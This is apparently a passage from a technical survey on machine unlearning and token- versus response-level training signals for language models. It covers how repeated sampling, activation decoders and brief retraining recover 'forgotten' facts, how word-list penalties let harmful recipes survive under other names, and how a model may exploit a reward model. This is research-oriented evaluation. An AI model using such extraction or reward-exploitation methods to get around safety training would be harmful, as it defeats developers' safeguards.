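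To reduce leakage, Scholten and colleagues add a term to the unlearning loss that lowers the entropy of the next-token distribution on the answers to be forgotten. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so lowering it makes the model give nearly the same response every time. A smaller term with the opposite sign preserves variety on other questions. They also set the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in a response exceeds a threshold. In their tests, the spread of leakage scores fell toward zero as they increased the entropy term, with little effect on the model's general ability.

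This approach works only if the most likely response is safe, because a model whose responses barely vary will leak in either nearly every sample or almost none. The entropy term also applies only at prefixes of the stored answers, so it may not reduce variety in responses that begin differently.

### The most revealing of k responses

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a measure, leak@k, that is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ responses:

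$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\big].$$

Each $S_j$ is the score of one response, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete leak. If scores can only be 0 or 1, leak@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ responses leaks. The reported figure is leak@k averaged over all questions.

The simplest way to estimate it is to draw $k$ responses and take the highest score, but the result is noisy. They instead draw $n=200$ responses to each question and average over every possible selection of $k$ from them. If $c$ of the 200 leak, the share of selections that contain at least one leak is

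$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With two leaks among 200 responses, this gives an estimated probability of at least one leak of 0.01 for one sample, 0.54 for 64 and 0.87 for 128. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated experiments. Putting the observed rate of 1% into $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 0.72 for 128 samples. That method's estimates are too low on average, because the formula is curved and random errors in the observed rate don't cancel out.

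For graded scores, the same calculation applies at each threshold. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest and $s_{(0)}=0$, the estimate is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_{(j)}-s_{(j-1)}\big)\left(1-\binom{j-1}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right).$$

They tested Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, Llama-2-7B on the news part of MUSE, and Zephyr-7B on the biology part of WMDP, with up to 128 samples per question. Temperature and top-p ranged from 0 to 1.

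On TOFU, a small language model judges whether a response implies the correct answer, because the answers are full sentences and word overlap would be misleading. When a model wrote that an author of historical fiction writes "in the genre of fantasy", ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, scored the answer 0.8, while the entailment judge scored it 0. But the entailment judge misses partial leaks. One unlearned model called the author from Tel Aviv "Yossi Ben-David", and the response counted as safe even though the surname is correct.

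### One token can open the way

Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the leaks to the first sensitive token. Greedy decoding never picks it, but sampling occasionally does, and the rest of the answer then becomes very likely. This is the same mechanism as in the two-step example, where harm is rare overall but likely after "comply".

The worked example is the £45.50 price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland. The unlearned model gave "4" a probability of 0.18 after the pound sign, but once it had written "£45.5", it gave the final "0" a probability of 0.86.

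These figures come from only two leaking samples out of 500. The final "0" is weak evidence of memory, since prices have two decimals and any model would probably continue "£45.5" with a zero. The mechanism is still plausible because models condition on their own text. A better test would compare these probabilities with the retrained model's at the same prefixes.

### What the TOFU results measure

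The table gives leak@k on TOFU at temperature 1 and top-p 1, so the model samples from its full distribution. The last column is the average score on questions about the authors whose information the model should retain.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples | Authors to remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
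| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO with entropy term | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.480 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.123 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the data to forget with ordinary training on the rest. BLUR-NPO uses the NPO loss but sets priorities between forgetting and remembering. LoUK is another earlier unlearning method. PMC trains the model on the responses of its own that a preference model scores highest. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE.

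For most methods, leakage rises steeply with the number of samples, and the methods' ranking can change. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in a single sample, but more often across 128 samples.

The retrained model's training data excludes these authors, yet it scores 0.169 with one sample and 0.622 with 128. Much of the measured leakage must therefore be guessing. An author has a limited number of plausible genres, so 128 guesses will often include the right one. Mistakes by the entailment judge could also raise the score, but RULE's very low figures suggest that such mistakes are rare, and GPT-4o-mini gave similar results as a judge.

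The other rows should be compared with the retrained model, which never learned the material. BLUR-NPO scores 0.552 after 128 samples, which is lower than the retrained model's score, so it does not indicate a serious failure. NPO does retain some of the material. With one sample, its score exceeds the retrained model's by 0.037, compared with 0.119 for the model before unlearning, so by this rough measure NPO removed about 69% of the excess. With 128 samples, the excesses are 0.123 and 0.264, so NPO removed only about 53%. Repeated sampling therefore exposes more of what NPO left behind, but far less than the rise in its score from 0.206 to 0.745 suggests.

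In this test, leakage rose about as steeply with the entropy term from Scholten and colleagues as without it. The test may be unfair, since Reisizadeh and colleagues trained the model with this term at a learning rate of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate they list for NPO. One would also expect this result if the term reduces variety only at the prefixes of stored answers.

### Leaks concentrate on some questions

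If every question leaked with the same probability of 0.206 in each sample, at least one leak would be practically certain within 128 samples. Even eight samples would give 0.84, but NPO's figure is 0.476. Since the samples for a given question are independent, the difference must arise because some questions leak often and others rarely or never.

Let $p$ be a question's probability of leaking in one sample. In the first two columns of the full results, NPO's average $p$ is 0.206 and its leak@2 is 0.293. Since leak@2 is the average of $2p-p^2$, the average of $p^2$ is 0.412 − 0.293 = 0.119. If one sample leaks, a second sample for the same question therefore leaks with probability 0.119/0.206, or 58%, compared with 21% for a sample from a question chosen at random.

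Reisizadeh and colleagues also split the NPO model's questions by their greedy response. The 19% that leaked under greedy decoding leaked in 62.4% of samples, and the other 81% leaked in 10.7% of samples. The samples that didn't leak in the first group nearly offset those that did in the second, so average leakage was similar under greedy decoding (19.0%) and sampling (20.5%). Greedy decoding thus estimated this model's average leakage fairly well but was a poor guide to which questions were safe.

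To summarize how leakage grows, they fit the curve

$$L_k = 1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma},$$

where $L_k$ is leak@k and a smaller $\gamma$ means slower growth. For NPO, $\gamma$ is 0.223, and the curve gives 0.73 at 128 samples, close to the measured 0.745. It fits LoUK much less well, giving 0.52 instead of 0.602. Extrapolating such a curve to thousands of samples could badly underestimate the leakage of a method that looks good at first.

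### Why top-p matters more than temperature

On TOFU, leakage rose with the number of samples when top-p was 1, even at temperature 0.2, but stayed almost constant when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1.

Top-p can remove an unlikely token entirely, while lowering the temperature only makes it rarer, and this explains most of the difference. Suppose the next token is one of two harmless tokens, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.30, or a sensitive one with probability 0.15. Top-p at 0.2 keeps only the most likely token, which is equivalent to greedy decoding. Temperature 0.2 with top-p at 1 reduces the sensitive token's probability to about 0.0014, but the chance that it appears at least once in 128 samples is still 0.17.

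However, a top-p of 0.2 is extreme, and the sensitive token in this example could still be sampled at the milder value of 0.9. On MUSE, leakage also increased at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.2. This can happen when the most likely token has a probability below 0.2, because the cutoff then keeps several tokens. A low top-p can therefore hide a leak, but it doesn't protect against leaks in general.

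The WMDP results need more caution because a rising multiple-choice score under repeated sampling is weak evidence of knowledge. Random guessing among four options produces at least one right answer in eight attempts 90% of the time. Free-form answers are more informative. In these answers, a model unlearned with RMU, which scrambles the network's internal representations of the target material, leaked more as the number of samples grew at temperature 1 and top-p 1. It leaked almost nothing when both settings were 0.2.

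The NPO model's WMDP score didn't rise, but the model had stopped answering properly. It often wrote gibberish, and when Reisizadeh and colleagues added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that 94.2% of the time.

### Training on the model's own leaks

RULE extends the training data with the model's own leaking responses. On TOFU, it starts with ordinary unlearning and then repeats three steps, three times over:

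1. Sample 20 responses to each question about the authors to forget, and five to each question about the others.
2. Keep the responses that the entailment judge says contain the correct answer, and add them to the matching dataset.
3. Continue unlearning on the larger datasets.

RULE resembles the sequence-level remedy of Li and colleagues from the previous section, which also unlearns answers sampled from the model. RULE's filter avoids a weakness of that remedy by keeping harmless refusals out of the texts that training makes less likely.

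On TOFU, leakage after 128 samples falls to 0.041, and the score on the other authors is the highest in the table. PMC also leaks little, but it loses more than a third of its score on the authors it is meant to retain.

The TOFU test favors RULE, though, because RULE trains on the same 400 questions that the evaluation uses, and the entailment judge that selects its training samples also scores the final model. MUSE is a fairer test, because GPT-4o wrote separate training questions from the articles and Reisizadeh and colleagues checked that none of them overlapped with the test. On MUSE, RULE started from the BLUR-NPO model and reduced the 128-sample score from 0.79 to 0.68, but the single-sample score rose slightly, from 0.12 to 0.15. The score on material to remember fell from 0.24 to 0.20.

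RULE also can't train on leaks it never samples. A leak with a probability of one in 1,000 has about a 6% chance of appearing in the 60 samples each question gets over three rounds. This may be why leakage on TOFU still grows by about 40% between 64 and 128 samples, the last two sample counts in the table.

### Suppressed or never learned

RULE's score of 0.041 is far below the retrained model's 0.622. A model never trained on these authors would still guess many of the answers correctly in 128 attempts, so RULE has taught the model to avoid the right answers. A developer may want this for dangerous instructions, but it differs from never having learned the facts.

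Avoiding the correct answer can reveal it. Suppose a question has ten plausible answers. A model that never learned the correct one and picks at random would almost certainly name all ten in 128 samples. If the unlearned model names only nine, a user can infer that the missing answer is correct.

A model could have a leak@k of zero at every $k$ and still contain the facts, as Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* Their proof uses the last step of the network, which turns an internal vector into a score for each token. If moving the vector in some direction adds the same amount to every score, no probability changes, so no number of samples can reveal information stored along that direction.

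To look for such information, they trained a small decoder on the activations at each layer, using some of the forgotten answers, and tested it on the rest. One MUSE question asks when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the decoder recovered the correct year, 2005, from a layer near the end. One correct year could be a lucky guess, but they found substantial recoverable information across all three benchmarks. After 75 steps of further training on a small part of the forgotten data, models unlearned with the existing methods they tested also showed a striking recovery of the "forgotten" facts.

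Their remedy, PARS, trains the model against such decoders at several layers at once. On TOFU, it achieved a perfect forgetting score under the entailment test, but it reduced leak@64 by 82.7%, so some leakage remained. Decoders and retraining require access to the weights, while anyone who can query a model can sample it repeatedly. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for multi-step reasoning questions, therefore includes sampling among its methods for recovering unlearned knowledge.

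### Weighting the tokens that carry the fact

If a leak depends on a few sensitive tokens, unlearning could concentrate on those. In "The author is named Moshe Ben-David", only the name is private, and lowering the probability of "The author is" mainly damages the model's English. Several recent methods therefore weight each token by how much of the target knowledge it carries.

In *Unlearning What Matters*, Wu and Zhou (2026) find the tokens that carry a fact by masking all the nouns in the question and measuring how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. They combine this change with the model's uncertainty at each position and apply the unlearning loss only to the top 20% of tokens. Their theory assumes that the other tokens contribute only noise to forgetting. Under that assumption, if 4 tokens in a 20-token answer carry the fact, dropping the rest improves the signal-to-noise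 ratio roughly fivefold.

With Qwen3-8B on TOFU, limiting NPO to the selected tokens reduced extraction strength on the forgotten authors from 0.168 to 0.114 and raised it on the others from 0.493 to 0.639. Extraction strength is the largest share of an answer that a model can complete word for word, under greedy decoding, when given the opening. A model that needs the first 3 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.85. A model that always gets the last token wrong scores 0, no matter how much of the answer it reveals. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that they haven't evaluated adversarial probing.

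Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, learn the token weights during unlearning. They treat a token as carrying the fact if the model can unlearn that token without getting worse on the data it should keep. Common words fail this test because the model also needs them for that data. A linear function of the model's activations assigns the weights, and training alternates between updating the model and updating this function.

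The evaluation measures forgetting by rewording each question several times, with and without example questions in the prompt, and taking the worst score from a judge model. The wording varies, but the responses are still decoded greedily. The table shows how far the judge's worst-case score fell on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. A 100% drop would be complete forgetting.

| Token weights | Gradient ascent | Saturated loss | Saturated loss adjusted to the weights |
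|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 47.4% | 90.2% | same as saturated |
| Learned | 31.0% | 61.9% | 84.4% |

Plain gradient ascent produced poor forgetting even with perfect knowledge of which tokens matter, so the choice of loss was at least as important as the choice of tokens. The results also confirm that extraction strength can mislead. A competing method that targets nouns almost matched the proposed method on the difference in extraction strength between remembered and forgotten authors (0.712 against 0.717), but its forgetting score was 40.9%, against 84.4% for the proposed method.

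The saturated loss has a property that matters under repeated sampling. For a token with probability $p$, the loss is

$$p^{\beta}\log p,$$

which is lowest at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$. Once the token's probability has fallen that far, the loss stops pushing it down. With $\beta=0.2$, this happens at 0.0067. If the fact is a single token, 128 samples would then reveal it with probability 0.58. With $\beta=0.1$, the stopping point is 0.000045 and the risk is about 0.6%. A greedy evaluation would probably not distinguish the two settings, so anyone who expects repeated queries should choose $\beta$ with the number of samples in mind.

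*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) relies most directly on the first-token mechanism. Its method, PALU, changes the model's predictions only at the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase, where it pulls the scores of the 5,000 most likely tokens toward a common value. Including more tokens brought virtually no further improvement in forgetting on TOFU. If the 5,000 scores became equal, no token could have a probability above 0.0002, and the chance that any of 128 samples would produce the phrase's first token would be at most about 2.5%.

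PALU raises entropy, whereas Scholten and colleagues lower it. Low entropy makes the model repeat one answer, so that answer must be safe. High entropy makes each sample a new guess, which is nearly harmless for a fact with thousands of possible values, such as a full name, but not for a fact with ten.

All of these methods, like the token-level remedy of Li and colleagues, apply their loss terms at prefixes of the stored answers. The stored sentence about the author from Tel Aviv begins "The author born in Tel Aviv", but the NPO model leaked the name after "The full name of the author is". Extra weight on the name in the stored sentence may or may not carry over to this other opening. If a sampled response gets past the three tokens PALU targets, no unlearning term covers the rest of the phrase.

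PALU also makes forgotten texts score as less familiar than they do in a retrained model. Zhai and colleagues measured how often a forgotten text scored as more familiar than an unseen one, where 50% would mean no difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, this happened 36% of the time with the retrained model and 14% with PALU. Given one forgotten and one unseen text, someone could therefore identify the forgotten one 86% of the time under PALU by picking the less familiar of the two.

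The main experiments with these three token-weighting methods, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, don't include repeated sampling. The test would take little time on TOFU. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Reisizadeh and colleagues generated 200 responses to each of the 400 questions in 10 minutes and scored them in another 30.

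## Do rewards on tokens or on whole responses close the gap?

The unlearning methods at the end of the last section apply their losses at prefixes of stored answers, whereas reinforcement learning trains on responses the model writes itself. A reward model or an automatic checker scores each complete response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the score describes the whole response, this should close part of the gap between what training measures and what people want. But the updates still apply to individual tokens, and the result depends heavily on how training assigns the score to them.

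### One score for every token

For a response $y$ with score $R(x,y)$, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard update direction as

$$\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The baseline $b(x)$ might be the average score of several responses to the same prompt. The update makes every token in a response more likely if the response scores above the baseline, and less likely if it scores below.

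Suppose a 400-token answer about household chemicals contains one dangerous sentence of 20 tokens, and scores 0 where most answers score 1. The update pushes down the 380 harmless tokens as hard as the 20 dangerous ones. Over many samples, the pushes on harmless tokens cancel, because the same wording also appears in answers that score well. The update is therefore right on average but very noisy. Working out which tokens caused the low score is known as the credit-assignment problem. Token-level rewards are meant to reduce the noise by scoring tokens separately, but they also give the developer another way to reward the wrong thing by mistake.

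### Token rewards that leave the best model unchanged

If the token rewards of every response add up to its score $R$, the same model maximises both. Adding a constant that depends only on the prompt changes nothing either, and Ng, Harada and Russell used this in 1999 to define potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the prefix, set it to zero for complete responses, and add to each token's reward the change in $\Phi$ that the token causes. The changes telescope:

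$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(x,y_{\le t})-\Phi(x,y_{<t})\big] = -\Phi(x).$$

Every response to the prompt loses the same amount, so the ranking of responses stays as it was.

A natural choice for $\Phi$ is the expected final score given the prefix. Each token's total reward is then its advantage, the change it causes in the expected score. If a harmless response scores 1 and a harmful one 0, a token's advantage is Young's change in expected harm with the sign reversed. In the two-step example, "refuse" gets 0.009 and "comply" gets −0.891, even in the occasional response where "comply" turns out harmless.

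*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the advantages of any reference model, even a bad one, can be used as step rewards without changing which model is best. Using the reference model's expected scores instead can fail, and the paper constructs a case where doing so loses at least a third of the maximum reward.

For example, a user might ask about medication doses. A flat refusal always scores 0.9. A careful explanation scores 1 if it ends well and 0 if it ends badly. The reference model refuses half the time, and half of its explanations end well, so its expected score at the start is 0.7.

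| Response | True score | Expected score after each step | Sum of expected scores | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9 | 0.9, then 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Explanation that ends well | 1.0 | 0.5, then 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Explanation that ends badly | 0 | 0.5, then 0 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

Adding up expected scores makes refusal look best, because the scores reflect how poorly the reference model handles explanations, even when they are used to judge a model that could do better. It also favors long responses, since each extra step with an expected score of 0.9 adds 0.9 to the total. Jia and colleagues say that developers widely use approximate expected scores in this way.

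### A penalty on listed words

A developer can also set token rewards without using the response score. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from giving recipes for a poison and penalises the chemical's name. The model can still give the recipe under a brand name, and the penalty also applies to useful warnings that name the chemical. The table compares this penalty with one on the recipes themselves. Both penalties have strength 5 and are combined with training that keeps the model close to its starting point, so the best model multiplies the starting probability of each penalised response by $e^{-5}$ and rescales.

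| Response | Before | Penalty on recipes | Penalty on the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe with the name | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Recipe without the name | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.328 |
| Warning with the name | 0.20 | 0.495 | 0.004 |
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.495 | 0.656 |
| Probability of harm | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.339 |

A developer who tracks the name would see it drop from 70% of responses to 1.5%, but a third of the responses are still recipes, and the warnings have almost disappeared. A stronger penalty doesn't help, because the probability of harm levels off at one third. This is the problem of many wordings, and letting the model write its own training text doesn't fix it.

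Some safety methods use lists of tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) ranks tokens by how much their probabilities differ between Qwen2.5-7B and its safety-trained version on harmful questions. It then constrains the top 50, rather than rewarding them, during later fine-tuning to preserve the model's safety training. This is a better use of a list than banning words, because a high probability on a refusal leaves little probability for other responses. But the method still relies on particular words as a proxy for safe behavior.

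*Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) proposes a safety reward on tokens 20 to 60 of the response for diffusion language models, which don't have to write strictly from left to right. The reward rises when the model favors a sentence from a fixed set of refusals at these positions, and falls when it favors one from a fixed set of harmful continuations. If an attacker controls the opening, the model should then stop before the harmful text gets long. Rewarding the middle tokens addresses unfamiliar openings, but the reward still depends on the wording of the fixed sentences.

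### Splitting one score over many tokens

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the response score in two stages. It first gives each sentence a share, based on how the reward model's score changes when that sentence is replaced with alternatives. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The sentence shares add up to the response score, and the token shares add up to their sentence's share.

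Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on a standard set of human preferences. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred their method's responses in about 53% of comparisons with ordinary whole-response training, and preferred the ordinary responses in 36.5%. The margin over a version that only divided the score among tokens was smaller, at about 49% to 42%. That token-only version was also more likely to become unstable early in training, especially at high learning rates. The researchers argue that people judge claims and sentences, so dividing a noisy score among smaller units mainly amplifies the noise.

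The full method also moved the model furthest from its starting point. That could mean the model was exploiting the reward model, but an outside judge preferred the results, which suggests that at least some of the gain is real. The method also did well in most comparisons on other datasets, and the test sets included collections of harmful requests. But a win rate is a poor measure of rare harm, because a judge can strongly prefer the politer of two models that both refuse 99.9% of the time.

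Keeping the total fixed is also a weaker guarantee than it looks. It protects the best model only if training credits each token with everything its choice affects. Suppose a response has a fixed first sentence and two possible endings:

| | Score of the whole response | First sentence's share | Ending's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ending | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Bad ending | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

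Both rows add up correctly, but training that credits the ending only with its own share favors the bad ending. The first sentence's share depends on the text after it, so the ending affects a reward it isn't credited with. Advantages avoid this because each one is determined as soon as its token is written. Chen, Zhu and colleagues implement their split by scaling the whole response's advantage separately for each token, with clipping, so the fixed total doesn't by itself guarantee that their training has the right target.

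### Is feedback on each step easier to learn from?

Having people check each step of a response adds information that dividing up a single score does not, but it costs far more. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on step-by-step labels picked correct mathematics solutions from 500 candidates more reliably than models trained on outcomes, regardless of how much data each had. This comparison tested how well the reward models chose among finished solutions, but not how well they would train the model that writes them.

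Jia and colleagues ask whether learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder than learning from step rewards. Their method takes responses with only a total score, uses least squares to fit step rewards that add up to the total, and passes them to any algorithm that needs step rewards. The danger is that large errors on two steps cancel, so that the total looks right. They prove that this can't do serious harm if the data covers the relevant situations well. The proof uses different beginnings that lead to the same state. If errors before and after that state varied a lot, they could not cancel in every combination of beginning and ending. With such coverage, outcome feedback therefore needs at most polynomially more data than step feedback as responses get longer.

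This is less reassuring for language models, because the state is the entire prefix and two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage then essentially becomes coverage of whole responses. If the new model gives each of 20 tokens in a response twice the probability that the model that supplied the data gave it, the response becomes about a million times as likely, and the bound on the amount of data grows in proportion. The theorem still gives similar guarantees for the two kinds of feedback, but with coverage this poor, neither guarantee is useful.

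Even "polynomially more" can be a lot in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) constructs reasoning chains with one unreliable step hidden among $n$, and outcome feedback then needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100.

The comparison between outcome and step feedback also changes when the learner has to explore for itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes alone under suitable conditions. It also constructs a two-step problem where outcome feedback needs exponentially more samples than step feedback. The gap is exponential in the number of parameters of the reward function, so even short responses can require many more samples if the reward has a complicated structure.

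### Ratios for tokens and for whole responses

The update formula assumes that the current model wrote the responses. Developers usually generate a large batch and then make several updates from it, so after the first update the responses come from a slightly older model. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each response by how much more likely it has become:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{P_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

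This product is exact on average, but over thousands of tokens it can become enormous or tiny. Most methods therefore weight each token by its own ratio. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain when this works. Write each token's ratio as $1+\delta_t$. If the $\delta_t$ are small,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t,$$

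and the right-hand side leads to the token-level objective. When the old and new models are identical, the two objectives have exactly the same gradient. As the models move apart, the approximation depends on the total change over the response, so a change that is harmless for one token may not be harmless for a thousand:

| Ratio at each of 1,000 tokens | Exact product | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
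| 1.0001 | 1.105 | 1.100 |
| 1.001 | 2.72 | 2.00 |
| 1.01 | about 21,000 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | −9 |

Real ratios lie on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, so these are bad cases. The last row has a negative ratio of probabilities, which is impossible.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues identify two sources of the gap. One is staleness, which comes from making several updates on the same batch. The other is that the programs that generate text and compute gradients give slightly different probabilities, even with identical weights. Mixture-of-experts models make both worse because they send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones the token goes through.

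Their experiments used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics. With one update per batch, the token-level method trained stably as long as it corrected for the software mismatch. Without the correction, training collapsed quickly. Dividing the objective by response length kept training stable but gave worse results. With several updates per batch, stable training also required clipping, which ignores tokens whose ratios have moved too far, and routing replay, which reuses the recorded routes through the subnetworks.

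Some of the same researchers had argued for a different remedy a few months earlier. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, maintain that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. Their method, GSPO, gives each response one ratio,

$$s = \left(\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T},$$

and keeps or clips the response as a whole. It clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, a standard method with token ratios, yet learned faster and did not need routing replay.

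GSPO's ratio only approximates the exact weight. If a 1,000-token response becomes half as likely, its correct weight is 0.5, but $s$ is 0.9993. The ratio therefore affects training more through which responses are discarded than through how the rest are weighted. It also allows longer responses to change more before they are discarded. With the paper's clipping range of 0.9997 to 1.0004, the probability of a 1,000-token response can move between 0.74 and 1.49 times its old value before clipping applies. For 10,000 tokens, the range is 0.05 to 55 times. So GSPO's results are good evidence that treating responses as units stabilises training, but they don't show that GSPO optimises the expected score exactly.

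### How far the approximation can be trusted

In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) bound the difference between the real change in average reward and the change that the token-level objective predicts. For responses of 4,096 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any prefix, the classical bound on this error is 1,677. Their best bound, which also uses the divergence between whole responses, is 4.1. The average reward can't change by more than 1, so even the 4.1 bound rules out almost nothing in this example, although they describe the new guarantees as non-vacuous.

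Their bounds all depend on the largest divergence at any prefix. They prove that no limit on the average divergence can control the largest one, because a rare prefix, such as "comply" in the two-step example, hardly affects the average.

They therefore discard a whole response if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B, this kept training stable, while clipping individual tokens made the instability worse. The theoretical guarantee also requires the threshold to hold at every prefix the model could reach. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that discarded responses can show that this condition fails. A run with few discards is evidence that the condition holds, but can't rule out a violation at a prefix that nobody sampled.

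### A teacher at the model's own prefixes

On-policy distillation keeps a per-token loss but applies it to responses that the student model writes. A stronger teacher model supplies its own next-token distribution at every prefix of the response, and training reduces the divergence between the student's distribution and the teacher's.

Older methods had parts of this idea. Scheduled sampling used the model's own tokens as prefixes but still took its targets from the stored text. Minimum-risk training, from machine translation, dropped the stored target for each token. It minimises the average error of the model's own outputs,

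$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\text{error}(y),$$

which leaves one score per response and brings back the credit-assignment problem. With a teacher, every token has a suitable target, as in DAgger, and no person has to write one.

The most common version, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), looks only at the token the student actually wrote. Its loss is

$$\log P_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})-\log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t}),$$

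which on average equals the KL divergence at that prefix. Other versions compare the full vocabulary or the most likely tokens.

This update usually leaves out a token's effect on the divergence later in the response (see the first section), which makes it less noisy. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) bounds the update's worst-case variance by a quantity that grows with $T^2$, where $T$ is the response length, compared with $T^4$ for the whole-response version. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by 16.

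The evidence is mixed on whether adding the missing part would help. When Tang and Munos distilled a model with 70 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, proper whole-response updates reduced the divergence between the two models fastest, while one token-level version made little progress. But *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) proves that whole-response distillation can take exponentially longer than token-level distillation to reach a high success rate. The whole-response objective favors tokens after which the student and teacher already agree, even if the teacher would rarely produce those tokens.

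In safety training, this could push a model in the wrong direction. Suppose the student starts with "refuse" or "comply" at probability 0.5 each, and the teacher starts with "refuse" 99% of the time. After "comply", the two models write the same text. After "refuse", their wording differs, with a total divergence of 10 over 50 tokens.

| First token | Cost at this token | Divergence afterwards | Total |
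|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse" | −0.7 | 10 | 9.3 |
| "Comply" | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 |

The token-level update compares the first column of losses and makes refusal more likely. The whole-response update compares the totals and at first makes compliance more likely. It makes refusal more likely only once the student has learned to word its refusals like the teacher. In the first section's example, the part that common code leaves out would have made "comply" rarer, so that part can make compliance either more or less likely.

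With several teachers, the token-level and whole-response objectives can have different targets. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the whole-response optimum weights each token by how much the teachers agree on what follows it. Suppose two teachers both give openings A and B a probability of 50%. After A they agree completely, but after B each gives 99% to a continuation that the other gives 1%. Matching the teachers token by token leaves A at 50%, while the whole-response target raises it to 83%. A developer who combines a cautious teacher with a helpful one would therefore get different behavior from the two objectives, even with perfect training.

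The direction of the divergence also matters. Reverse KL, the usual choice, weights each token by the student's probability, while forward KL uses the teacher's. Suppose that after some prefix, the teacher turns back to a refusal with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.001. The gradient on the refusal token's score then has magnitude 0.009 under reverse KL and 0.899 under forward KL. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that reverse KL puts little direct penalty on a student for missing behavior it never explores. In one test in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, the student picked up the teacher's knowledge about programming interfaces under forward KL but hardly any of it under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore looks like the better choice for teaching a model to recover from a harmful opening.

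### A loss that converges while the text falls apart

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats the teacher's log-probability as a reward for each token and compares a successful run with a failed one. The table gives results on competition mathematics problems from 2024 to 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the length limit | Severe repetition |
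|---|---|---|---|
| First student, before | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| First student, after | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Its teacher | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Second student, before | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Second student, after | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |
| Its teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

The loss converged smoothly in both runs. The second teacher rarely produces rambling responses, but even before training it gave better token scores to the student's overlong, repetitive responses than to the student's other responses. This is probably because the next word of a repeated sentence is easy to predict. The teacher would rarely start such a loop, but once one has begun, it gives each further repetition a high probability. Average accuracy rose by 3.08 points with the same teacher when training excluded responses that reached the length limit.

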